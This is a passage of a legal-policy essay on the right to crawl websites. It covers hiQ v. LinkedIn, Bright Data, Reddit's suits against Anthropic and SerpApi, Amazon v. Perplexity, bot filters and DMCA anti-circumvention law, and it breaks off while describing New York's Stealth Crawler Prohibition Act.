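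The CFAA can make access illegal, but it doesn't require anyone to provide it. For the duty to serve, hiQ relied on a California tort, intentional interference with contract. It had contracts with eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy that it couldn't perform without LinkedIn's data. LinkedIn knew about hiQ's business, had sent people to hiQ's conferences, and acted against hiQ within a month of announcing plans for a somewhat similar product. LinkedIn also didn't own the profiles, which belonged to its members. Berzon wrote that letting companies like LinkedIn decide "on any basis" who may use public data risked creating "information monopolies".

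The new company could hardly repeat this argument. It would need customers whose contracts depended on this particular news site, and a start-up may have no customers yet. The site also has better reasons for refusing than LinkedIn had, because it paid for the article and isn't trying to take over the company's product.

hiQ's success didn't last. Chen dissolved the order in August 2022 because hiQ was no longer in business. That autumn he ruled on the rest of the case, and his decision is the subject of *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ’s CFAA Wins Don’t Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog. LinkedIn's User Agreement, to which hiQ had agreed, plainly prohibited scraping, and hiQ had broken it. hiQ had also broken it through contractors who made fake accounts. Chen rejected the interference claim as well, because California law protects statements made in connection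 with litigation, including LinkedIn's letter. So the legal theory behind the duty to serve failed in the same case that had produced it.

hiQ still had two defences for a jury to consider, according to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022). They were waiver and estoppel, which in essence meant that LinkedIn had put up with the scraping for too long to complain. No jury heard them. In December 2022 hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, "whether logged in to a LinkedIn account or not". Under the *Stipulation and Proposed Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), it also had to delete the profiles it had collected and the software it had built to collect and analyse them. For an AI developer, an order like that could be much more serious than the money, especially if a court extended it to models trained on the data.

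hiQ even conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, partly because of the fake accounts. Those concessions set no precedent, as ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022) explains, because they were part of an agreement between the parties. The Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA still binds the courts below it.

### Whether the First Amendment protects scraping

Some scrapers claim a constitutional right to scrape. The fullest test of that claim was *Sandvig v. Barr*, brought by academics who wanted to find out whether employment websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job-seekers and employers and record what the sites showed them, which the sites' terms prohibited. They argued that the First Amendment protects gathering information as well as publishing it, so the government could not threaten them with prosecution under the CFAA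 for breaking a website's terms.

In 2018 Judge John Bates, of the federal court in Washington, allowed the case to go ahead and compared scraping to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. But in 2020 he decided that breaking a public website's terms isn't a crime under the CFAA, so he dismissed the researchers' case as moot without deciding their constitutional claim.

Even if Bates had agreed with them, the new company would have gained only a little. The First Amendment restrains the government, and the news site is a private business that can refuse anyone it likes. hiQ tried to avoid this limit by relying on California's constitution, which protects speech in some privately owned shopping centres, but in 2017 Chen declined to extend that rule to LinkedIn.

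A contract suit involves the government, since a judge has to enforce the contract. But in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent a source from suing two newspapers that had named him after promising confidentiality. The Court reasoned that the law of promises applies to everyone and that the newspapers had chosen to make their promise. A scraper who agreed to a site's terms is in much the same position.

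The free-speech argument is stronger when a public body runs the website. In 2023 a federal judge let the South Carolina NAACP pursue a First Amendment challenge to a ban on scraping the state's online court records. The group wanted the records to find tenants facing eviction. Free speech is therefore a good reason for a liability shield, which limits what the state can punish. It is a much weaker reason for a contract override, and almost no reason to make a private site serve a crawler.

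### When a crawler's operator has agreed to anything

hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's agreement. When a crawler's operator has accepted nothing, courts disagree about how much its knowledge of the terms matters.

In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held Verio to terms it had never accepted. Verio queried Register.com's database of domain owners every day, and each time it saw the terms only after receiving the data. The court compared this to a visitor at a roadside stand who sees the price of an apple only after biting into it. The visitor might get the first apple free, but can't come back every day and claim not to know that apples cost money. A Texas court reasoned similarly in 2021 when it ordered the travel site Kiwi.com, which had been warned repeatedly, to stop scraping Southwest Airlines' website.

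The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014) that a link to the terms on every page isn't enough by itself to bind a customer who never saw them. But a letter from the news site's lawyers would make it hard for the new company to claim it didn't know about the terms. The company's best remaining argument is that knowing about an offer isn't the same as accepting it. If a shopkeeper posts a notice saying that anyone who looks in the window owes a dollar, passers-by who know about the notice don't owe anything. But Verio, unlike the passers-by, took something of value from a private computer, and a crawler does too.

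The news site has a much simpler case if the company has an account with it. To buy an advertisement or a subscription, the company will probably have to accept terms that also cover its crawler.

### Meta's terms and the logged-out scraper

Even when a scraper has an account, the terms still have to cover the scraping. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, had accounts with Facebook and Instagram, and Meta had been its customer. When Meta told it to stop scraping, Bright Data closed its accounts. *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Meta sued, saying its terms still applied after the closure.

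Meta's terms governed "your use" of its products. In its contract claim against Bright Data, Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses it by sending a request to its servers, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*. Judge Chen disagreed in January 2024. He read the terms as applying to people using accounts, and noted that visitors didn't see any terms until they registered. Meta lost the claim because it had no proof that Bright Data had scraped while logged in.

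Chen let Meta continue with a claim that Bright Data had interfered with its contracts, but Meta dropped the case within weeks. It has since rewritten its terms to forbid automated collection whether or not the collector is logged in. The new wording covers logged-out collection by companies with accounts, but it doesn't show that visitors without accounts have agreed to the terms.

### X's terms and copyright law

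X lost to Bright Data for a different reason, which it couldn't easily fix by rewriting its terms. Judge William Alsup, of the same court as Chen, dismissed X's complaint in May 2024. He found that X hadn't shown any damage to support its claims about access to its servers. He also held that federal copyright law displaced X's state-law claims over the copying and selling of public posts, even if Bright Data had agreed to the terms.

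Courts usually ask whether a state-law claim is equivalent to a copyright claim, because the Copyright Act expressly displaces state claims that are. Genius, a lyrics site whose terms forbade commercial copying, found its transcriptions in Google's search results. It didn't own the lyrics, so it sued Google for breach of contract. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York applied the Copyright Act's rule and rejected the claim.

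Alsup instead asked whether enforcing the terms would interfere with what Congress was trying to achieve, a test called conflict preemption. Congress gives authors some exclusive rights and leaves other uses free, including fair use and the use of facts. X's users own their posts, and X has only a licence to them. Yet X wanted to use what Alsup called a "massive regime of adhesive terms", as quoted in Property, intangible (2024), to stop others from copying them. Alsup also asked why X didn't take ownership of the posts. According to Courthouse News, the answer was that X might then lose its legal protection from liability for what users publish.

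In November 2024, Judge Alsup let X file a new complaint about access to its servers, but not about scraping and copying (MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024)).

This is as close as American law comes to a contract override, but the news site could argue that its case is different. It owns the copyright in most of its articles, or has an exclusive licence, so it isn't trying to control other people's writing. Alsup's reasoning would still help the new company if the site's terms forbade it from using facts or making fair use of the articles. Other judges may not follow him, because many courts treat a contract as a private arrangement that binds only the people who made it and so doesn't compete with copyright.

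### Reddit v. Anthropic

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company had scraped Reddit users' posts to train Claude. Reddit made no copyright claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists five state-law claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition.

Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court. She wrote that Reddit was complaining about restrictions on "the method and purpose of access", strain on its servers, interference with its privacy promises to users, and false statements by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). The law firm Crowell &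 Moring expects other owners of online text to bring similar claims in state courts (*Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*, 2026).

The ruling decided which court should hear the case. No court has yet decided whether Anthropic broke a contract, and Anthropic can presumably argue conflict preemption again as a defence.

Thompson's ruling is partly compatible with Alsup's, though the two look like opposites. Alsup also let X bring claims about how Bright Data got into its servers, but he rejected claims about copying and selling the posts. If other courts draw the same line between access and copying, a term banning bots will be safer than one banning AI training on a publisher's articles. That would be awkward for publishers who object only to training. Reddit tries to cover both by referring to the *purpose* of access, and the California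 courts will have to decide whether that works.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI agents raise another problem, because it isn't obvious who visits the site when software acts for a user. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity its AI products weren't authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under the CFAA and California's equivalent. In March 2026 it won an order keeping the assistant out, because the district court thought a customer's permission couldn't substitute for Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)).

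The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. The details of the software decided the case, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets them out:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests pages from Amazon.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity.
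4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on where to go next.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is only a tool. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of such browsers criminals. Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to collect password-protected data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court replied that the judges in that case had mostly considered whether Power Ventures had authorization, and had assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook. Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, and on 10 September the court again refused to block Perplexity (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

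This ruling does not help a conventional crawler, which requests pages from its operator's own servers. The new company would do better if it offered a browser assistant that summarised the article for a reader who had opened it. Ropes & Gray draw the same conclusion for developers, and warn that the result could differ if the agent contacts a site directly.

The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, who clicked to accept them. In comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead of Perplexity. Few retailers want to sue their customers, so Amazon is more likely to argue that Perplexity induced them to break their agreements. The court expressly left such tort claims open.

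### From a shield to an override

A liability shield would apply the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA everywhere and extend it to state computer-trespass laws. The new company would then have about as much legal protection as hiQ had in the autumn of 2022, shortly before hiQ lost its case. The table shows how the news site's possible claims would fare if the company used its own servers to fetch the article at a modest speed. The override here protects any collection of public web data that doesn't impair the site.

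| Claim | Today | With a shield | With a shield and an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Probably fails in the Ninth Circuit, less certain elsewhere | Fails | Fails |
| State computer-trespass law | Varies by state | Fails | Fails |
| Trespass to chattels | Usually needs harm to the server | No change | No change |
| Breach of contract | Depends on whether the company agreed and on copyright preemption | No change | Fails |
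| Unjust enrichment or interference with contract | Possible | Possible | Depends on the drafting |

Congress has overridden contract terms before. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-contract clauses that forbid customers from posting honest reviews, and leaves the rest of the contract alone. Several countries' copyright laws also override terms that forbid certain kinds of text and data mining.

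The override would have to cover terms that the company accepted for some other reason, or else a site could put its scraping ban in the agreement for buying an advertisement. The override shouldn't cover a contract that the parties negotiated. If the company pays the news site for a feed of articles and promises not to crawl, it ought to keep the promise. Limiting the override to standard terms, as the 2016 Act does, would deal with both cases.

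The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, but Reddit's complaint shows how many other claims a lawyer can bring on the same facts. If the law voided only the contract term, the news site could sue for unjust enrichment and seek much the same remedy. The override would therefore have to bar any state claim based only on the protected collection.

### Whose servers are they?

The strongest objection to a right to crawl is that a site owns its servers and should be able to decide who uses them and on what conditions. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California accepted roughly this argument. Bidder's Edge gathered listings from many auction sites so people could search them together, and it sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. The court held that eBay's servers were private property to which eBay gave the public only conditional access. It ordered Bidder's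 Edge to stop, although the crawler used only a small fraction of eBay's capacity.

If a website can't set conditions on access, it may have to choose between allowing every use and closing its pages to the public. A museum doesn't face that choice, because it can admit visitors for free and still forbid flash photography. A publisher that can't enforce its terms has to rely on bot filters and logins, which inconvenience readers and block crawlers that the publisher would have tolerated. Terms can also protect a site's users. Reddit says its terms support the privacy promises it made to its users, and it can't keep those promises for copies held by a company that ignores the terms.

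Supporters of an override can reply that the site would keep the most important part of its property right, the power to refuse a request. It would lose only the power to send the page and then sue over a condition the visitor never discussed. The law already protects servers less than land. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that unwanted emails to Intel's employees were not trespass to chattels, because they neither damaged the company's computers nor threatened to. That decision undercut much of the reasoning in eBay's case. Supporters can also point out that a crawler may visit millions of sites, each with its own terms. Goldman makes a related point about people, who would face a "thicket" of legal risk if they had to check for permission before every visit. Goldman also expects server operators to claim more than they need whenever the law backs their wishes.

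I find the reply convincing for conditions that have nothing to do with the server. Unlike a limit on crawling speed, a ban on collecting public prices doesn't protect eBay's machines. The reply is weaker for a publisher. The news site spent money on the article, and a visit from a training crawler harms it much more by reducing its bargaining power than by using electricity. Copyright is supposed to deal with that loss, but if a court decides that training on the article is fair use, breach of the terms of service may be the only legal claim the site has left.

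A narrower override could protect search indexing and the collection of facts, and leave terms about AI training to ordinary contract law. It would let the new company build a search engine, but the company would have to keep the articles out of its training set or negotiate for them. The news site would have to prove any breach without seeing what the company did with its copies.

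## Bot blocking, paid crawling and anti-circumvention law

The news site can avoid arguing about its terms by using a filter to recognise the new company's crawler and withhold the article from it. The filter may also give the site a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US ban on circumvention. In 2026, two federal judges considered whether that law protects a filter that admits people and refuses bots. Both cases concerned the same filter and the same scraping company, but one judge dismissed her case and the other let most of his go ahead.

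### How sites recognise and refuse bots

A rate limit caps the number of requests from one network address or account in a given time, so the site doesn't have to work out which visitors are bots. Above the limit, the server responds more slowly or returns an error. Someone who opens five articles in ten minutes stays under the limit, but a crawler that requests fifty pages a second exceeds it.

A firewall applies rules to each request before it reaches the server. It may refuse particular user-agent strings, or addresses that belong to data centres, which few readers use. The news site's firewall can make an exception for Googlebot, but only from the addresses Google publishes, and still refuse the new company's crawler even though that crawler gives its real name.

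Browser checks test the visitor's software by sending a small program that an ordinary browser runs in the background, then examining the answer. Some checks require a calculation that takes a reader's browser a fraction of a second but adds up to a lot of computing for a crawler loading millions of pages. Many open-source projects adopted Anubis, a free tool of this kind, in 2025.

A CAPTCHA, such as a request to pick out the traffic lights in photographs, annoys most readers and shuts out some disabled ones, so sites tend to save it for visitors that other checks have flagged as suspicious. Services such as Cloudflare combine all these signals and let the site's owner decide how strict to be. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, so a block may reflect Cloudflare's choice more than the owner's.

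### Server bills and lost readers

Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, has published figures on what crawling costs it. In May 2024, a faulty crawler that repeatedly fetched the same files downloaded 73 terabytes, almost 10 of them in a single day, and the bandwidth cost more than $5,000. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers in general, its daily traffic fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200, which saved around $1,500 a month.

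The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, so serving those pages takes fewer resources. A crawler working through the whole site also requests obscure pages, which have to come from the main servers.

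Google makes the same complaint about bots that visit its search results. In December 2025 it sued the scraping company SerpApi, objecting to paying for "the massive burdens" that automated requests put on its computers (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results*, 2025). Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of requests a day, and that the number had risen by as much as 25,000% in two years (PPC Land, 2025). Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) estimates that those requests would be only 1.5–6.5% of all Google searches.

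Publishers' larger complaint is about lost readers. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to a large group of news sites had fallen by about a third in a year. Wikipedia's human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation blamed on both AI answers and more people looking for information on social video. Neither figure separates the effect of AI from other causes.

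Blocking crawlers reduces a site's server bill immediately, but it may not bring readers back. Many readers now stop at the AI summary in Google's own results, and blocking a new company's crawler doesn't change that. However, the site can then offer to sell the company access.

### Charging crawlers for pages

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a service called Pay per crawl with a limited group of customers. It uses a reply code, 402 or "payment required", that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and that sites had hardly used since. A sale works like this:

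1. A registered crawler asks for a page and proves its identity with a cryptographic signature.
2. The site answers with code 402 and a price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and states that it accepts the price.
4. Cloudflare sends the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the publisher.

A site can also publish a machine-readable licence. Under Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and Medium backed at its launch in September 2025, robots.txt points to a file of terms, which may require attribution, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl or each time an AI answer uses the page. A crawler can ignore this file as easily as a "disallow" line, so a publisher who wants to be paid still needs a filter to block crawlers that don't pay.

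There is little public evidence that either system has earned publishers much. Cloudflare said in August 2025 that its customers were sending over a billion 402 replies a day, but a 402 reply is only a request for payment, and the crawler's operator may not pay. No large AI developer had publicly agreed to pay under Really Simple Licensing when its first full version came out that December. The publicly known revenue comes from negotiated deals. Google's licence from Reddit was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies a bulk feed of its articles so that they don't need to crawl its servers, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the customers.

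A posted price could help a new company that is too small to interest publishers in negotiating. But at a tenth of a cent per page, a search engine that crawled 200 million pages a day, about Neeva's scale, would pay $200,000 a day, while Google would still pay nothing.

### Section 1201, element by element

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998, when film studios and software companies feared that people would break the digital locks on their products and share perfect copies online. Section 1201(a)(1) forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work, and section 1201(a)(2) forbids supplying tools or services for doing so. Section 1201(b) forbids supplying tools that defeat measures that let people see a work but not copy it.

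To win under section 1201(a)(1), a site has to establish each of the following:

- **A protected work.** Something behind the measure must be under copyright. A list of share prices usually isn't.
- **Effective control of access.** In its ordinary operation, the measure must require "information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. A password clearly does. The measure doesn't have to be hard to beat.
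- **The owner's authority.** The measure must apply that requirement with the authority of the copyright owner, who may not be the company running the website.
- **Circumvention.** The defendant must have avoided, bypassed, removed, deactivated or impaired the measure without the owner's authority. The statute also gives descrambling and decrypting as examples.

A plaintiff suing a supplier must also prove that the tool or service is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention.

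"Any person injured" may sue, and a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of how much the victim lost. Wilful violation for commercial gain is also a crime. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, but not from the bans on supplying tools for it.

Courts disagree about whether circumvention is unlawful when it leads to no copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about remote controls for garage doors, the Federal Circuit required a connection between circumvention and infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit required no such connection, but left open whether fair use could be a defence. The outcome of a case about a crawler that collects only facts could depend on which rule the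 court follows.

A bot filter is a much better candidate for a protection measure under Section 1201 than the robots.txt files in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, because it makes the visitor's browser do something before the page loads. Jenner & Block's *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* identifies long-standing disagreements about who may sue, what qualifies as a protection measure and what counts as circumvention, all of which came up in Google's case.

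### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, with about 42 employees, runs automated Google searches and sells the results as structured data. Marketers use the data to track how high their pages rank, and Perplexity has been a customer. Google introduced SearchGuard in January 2025 to stop this kind of collection. SearchGuard sends a browser check to visitors it doesn't recognise. A person's browser completes the check without the person noticing, but automated systems sending searches in bulk usually can't, and SearchGuard blocks them.

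Google brought two claims, one for circumventing SearchGuard and one for selling a service that did so. It made no claim for breach of contract or computer trespass. After the hiQ and Bright Data cases, such claims would have been hard to win against a scraper that never logs in.

The parties disagreed about what "circumvent" covers. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised automated searches as human ones and reused one browser's clearance for many others. Google reads this as bypassing, which the statute lists alongside decryption. SerpApi answered that it saw only what anybody can see in a normal browser. MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* quotes SerpApi as telling the court that the law is for "encrypted software and scrambled DVDs". SerpApi also calculated that the minimum award on Google's own figures would be $7.06 trillion, or $200 for each of about 35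 billion acts of circumvention. PPC Land reports that SerpApi offered this as evidence that Congress can't have meant the law to work this way.

On 20 July 2026 Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in northern California, accepted Google's reading of "circumvent" but dismissed the whole complaint. According to PPC Land's detailed account, she ruled that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, could sue without owning any copyright, and didn't have to show that SerpApi "sold" a tool, because providing a service is enough. But Google had described its results as publicly available information that only sometimes came with copyrighted material, such as a picture in a Knowledge Panel, the box of facts beside some results. She permanently dismissed the part of the case about results pages with no copyrighted material, because there SearchGuard wasn't controlling access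 to a protected work. For panels that did contain a copyrighted picture, Google hadn't alleged any facts showing that the picture's owner had authorized SearchGuard, and she gave it 21 days to add them.

In its new complaint, Google cited four sources of authority: its licence from Reddit, agreements with two companies it didn't identify, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi (2026) attacked all four in its August brief. It argued that Google hadn't shown the court any of the agreements, that a promise to protect content from "unauthorized access" might only mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers, and that a promise not to let third parties download content doesn't cover who may look at it. The only pictures Google gave as examples were of the baseball players Willie Mays and Babe Ruth, and SerpApi pointed out that the 1921 Babe Ruth photograph is in the public domain.

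The judge rejected all four sources and dismissed the case again on 9 November. Google had until 30 November to amend its complaint once more or lose the case for good, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*. As of early December, the press does not seem to have reported whether Google amended it. Schwartz also notes that the judge hasn't ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

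The July order, as PPC Land quotes it, covers search results "to the extent" that they contain no copyrighted content, so someone could still show that a particular snippet is protected. The Next Web went further than the order when it summarised the decision as finding that search results aren't copyrighted material. Google is badly placed to show that a snippet is protected, because the more copyrighted work it finds in its results, the more it draws attention to its own copying. Meredith Rose of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself into "a little bit of a corner", according to Novaknown.

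### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Two months before Google sued SerpApi, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet*, Reddit alleged that the three data companies had collected almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit was suing over a filter that belonged to Google, and SerpApi stresses in its own account of the case that Reddit never accuses it of visiting reddit.com.

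Judge Paul Engelmayer nevertheless let most of the DMCA claims proceed on 31 July 2026, eleven days after the first Google ruling. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he thought it plausible that some snippets were creative enough for copyright. The rule that short phrases can't be copyrighted applies to names and slogans, while some of these excerpts ran to several sentences.

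SerpApi and Perplexity argued that a measure can't control access to something any person can read. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that a check between a printer and its cartridge didn't control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software another way. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Engelmayer responded by comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens only for residents. SearchGuard checks each visitor, so the page isn't "freely readable" by a bot.

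Engelmayer's comparison fits the facts better, because every visitor to Google's results has to pass SearchGuard, whereas Lexmark's customers could go around the check. The wording of the statute also helps Reddit, since a browser check is a "process" that comes before access. Techdirt's real objection is that the law would treat someone who collects free pages like someone who cracks the encryption on a film, and it thinks Congress should abolish section 1201.

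Reddit did better than Google on the question of authority because it described its agreements in more detail. It alleged that its licence restricted how Google could use its data and required Google to protect the data from unauthorized access. Engelmayer held that an owner can authorize protection in general terms without approving a particular filter. Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that rewriting a licence for every new security method would be impractical. Google later cited the same licence in California, but mostly repeated Reddit's description of it and didn't persuade the judge there.

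Perplexity had argued that merely buying data that someone else scraped does not violate section 1201, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Engelmayer avoided most of that argument because Reddit had alleged that Perplexity set up the searches and ran them itself using SerpApi's tool, which would make it a direct circumventor. A company that buys a finished dataset has a better defence.

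Reddit lost its claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls who gets the page but doesn't limit copying afterwards. Engelmayer also held that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. In March, a California judge had found that similar claims by Reddit against Anthropic weren't really copyright claims, so Reddit's choice of court may matter a good deal.

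| Question | Google's case | Reddit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it doesn't own? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a copyrighted work behind the filter? | Only on some results pages | Plausibly, in some snippets |
| Did the owner authorize the filter? | Google failed to show it, twice | Plausibly |
| Did SerpApi circumvent the filter? | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Outcome so far | Dismissed on 20 July and 9 November | Main DMCA claims continue |

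Both judges decided only whether a complaint described a valid claim, so neither has found that SerpApi did what it is accused of. Neither decision binds other courts.

### The news site's own filter

The news site's position is much stronger than Google's. Its articles are copyrighted works and it owns most of them, so it can usually authorize a filter as the copyright owner. The two points on which Google lost would hardly arise. The site would have more trouble with a freelance photographer's picture or a news agency's story, but it could ask for the owner's permission in its contracts. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* similarly concludes from Engelmayer's ruling that businesses should document who may use protective technology and for what.

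The new company does not circumvent anything if its crawler identifies itself accurately and stops when the filter blocks it. If the crawler then returns posing as a human reader, the reasoning of both judges points towards liability. The company could owe at least $2 million for doing this to 10,000 articles, even if each visit cost the site only a fraction of a cent.

Just by installing a browser check, a publisher could gain a lot of power. It could sue a company over an article that anyone may read for free, and in the Ninth Circuit it might not have to show that the company infringed copyright. A company that wanted only the facts in the articles would face the same minimum damages as one that republished the articles.

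### What each right would do to a block

A liability shield leaves both blocking and section 1201 in place, so it would protect the new company on sites with no filter but help it much less on the news site. Congress could extend the shield by exempting all circumvention of bot filters, but publishers would then have only technical defences. A narrower change would punish circumvention only when it leads to infringement. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor of Aaron's Law, proposed this in the Unlocking Technology Act of 2013, which never became law. That rule would protect a company that collected only facts, but not one that republished articles.

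A contract override doesn't affect the filter either. A browser check works whether or not the visitor has agreed to anything, and section 1201 doesn't depend on an agreement between the site and the crawler. Permission to copy doesn't get the crawler past the filter, so it helps the company here only if the law also allows circumvention or requires the site to send the article.

An equal-access duty would limit how the site sets its filter. The site could keep a rate limit if it applied the same one to Googlebot and comparable crawlers, but charging per page would reopen the dispute over whether the visitors Google sends count as payment.

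A duty to serve is the only form of a right to crawl that directly forbids some blocking. The court order hiQ won in 2017 imposed such a duty on LinkedIn, for one crawler and one kind of page. A general duty would have to state how much crawling a site must accept.

### How much load a site would have to bear

Suppose the news site has 100,000 articles, each taking 0.2 megabytes to send without its pictures. Every qualifying crawler fetches each article once a month. The site pays seven cents per gigabyte, roughly what Read the Docs paid. Its server can produce 50 pages a second, and readers request 25 a second at the busiest time of day.

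| | 1 crawler | 20 crawlers | 200 crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent each month | 20 GB | 400 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Monthly bandwidth cost | $1.40 | $28 | $280 |
| Load if each crawler sends one request a second | 1 page a second | 20 pages a second | 200 pages a second |
| Time for all to finish if they share 10 requests a second | 2.8 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Bandwidth for text is cheap, but if the crawlers also fetched pictures and each article came to 5 megabytes, 200 crawlers would cost the site $7,000 a month. The request rate is the more immediate danger. At a seemingly modest one request a second each, 20 crawlers would fit within the server's spare capacity, but 200 would need eight times that capacity and could take the site down for readers.

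A limit on each crawler isn't enough, because the site can't control how many crawlers qualify. The law would also have to let the site cap their combined request rate. With a shared cap of 10 requests a second, even 200 crawlers could each finish in 23 days. That is much too slow for news, so a sensible rule would give new and changed articles priority. The site could also satisfy the duty by providing a bulk feed, like the one Wikimedia offers its customers.

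The rule should treat pages that a server creates on demand differently from stored pages. A Google results page doesn't exist until someone searches, and each search uses computing power. If a duty to serve covered such pages at the same rate as stored articles, it would make Google run SerpApi's searches for free. Google sells some access, but according to Novaknown, one of its search interfaces closes on 1 January 2027 and another is open only to selected partners. SerpApi's customers pay about $9–25 per thousand searches, compared with Google's $5, because they want more searches than Google will sell them. That seems to be a reason to regulate the price of search access.

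Site owners object that free access makes them pay for other companies' products. Supporters of a right to crawl can reply that sites could still set reasonable rate limits. A site could refuse excessive traffic, exclude large files and charge for anything above the cap. The Read the Docs example supports this reply on server costs, because any sensible version of the rule would have let the site stop the faulty crawler.

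But rate limits don't address the larger part of the objection, which is lost revenue. A company building an AI product needs to fetch each article only once, and it can do that at any speed the site sets. In the example, sending a million articles cost the site $14. If it could sell them at a cent each, it would get $10,000. If the law required the site to serve crawlers and allowed only a fee based on cost, the site would recover the $14 but lose the chance to earn the rest. The European Commission chose a similar fee rule for Google's search data.

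## Laws that would make crawlers identify themselves

The news site's filter can block the new company's crawler by name only if the crawler gives its real name. An operator can copy an ordinary browser's user-agent string and send requests through home internet connections, so that each seems to come from a different reader. Section 1201 may make this unlawful, but only if the filter protects a copyrighted work and the copyright owner has authorised the filter. Bills from the New York legislature and members of Congress in 2026 would penalise the disguise itself.

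A crawler could ignore robots.txt and copy a whole news site without violating these bills, as long as it truthfully stated who ran it and what it was for. The bills would still help the site, because a crawler that truthfully identifies itself is easy to block.

### New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), numbered S9934A, defines a crawler as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses" a website, and it expressly includes AI agents. It protects only a "covered news source", which has to meet four conditions:

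- It informs the public in much the way a newspaper or broadcaster does.
- It spends substantial labour, skill and money on its content, including original work.
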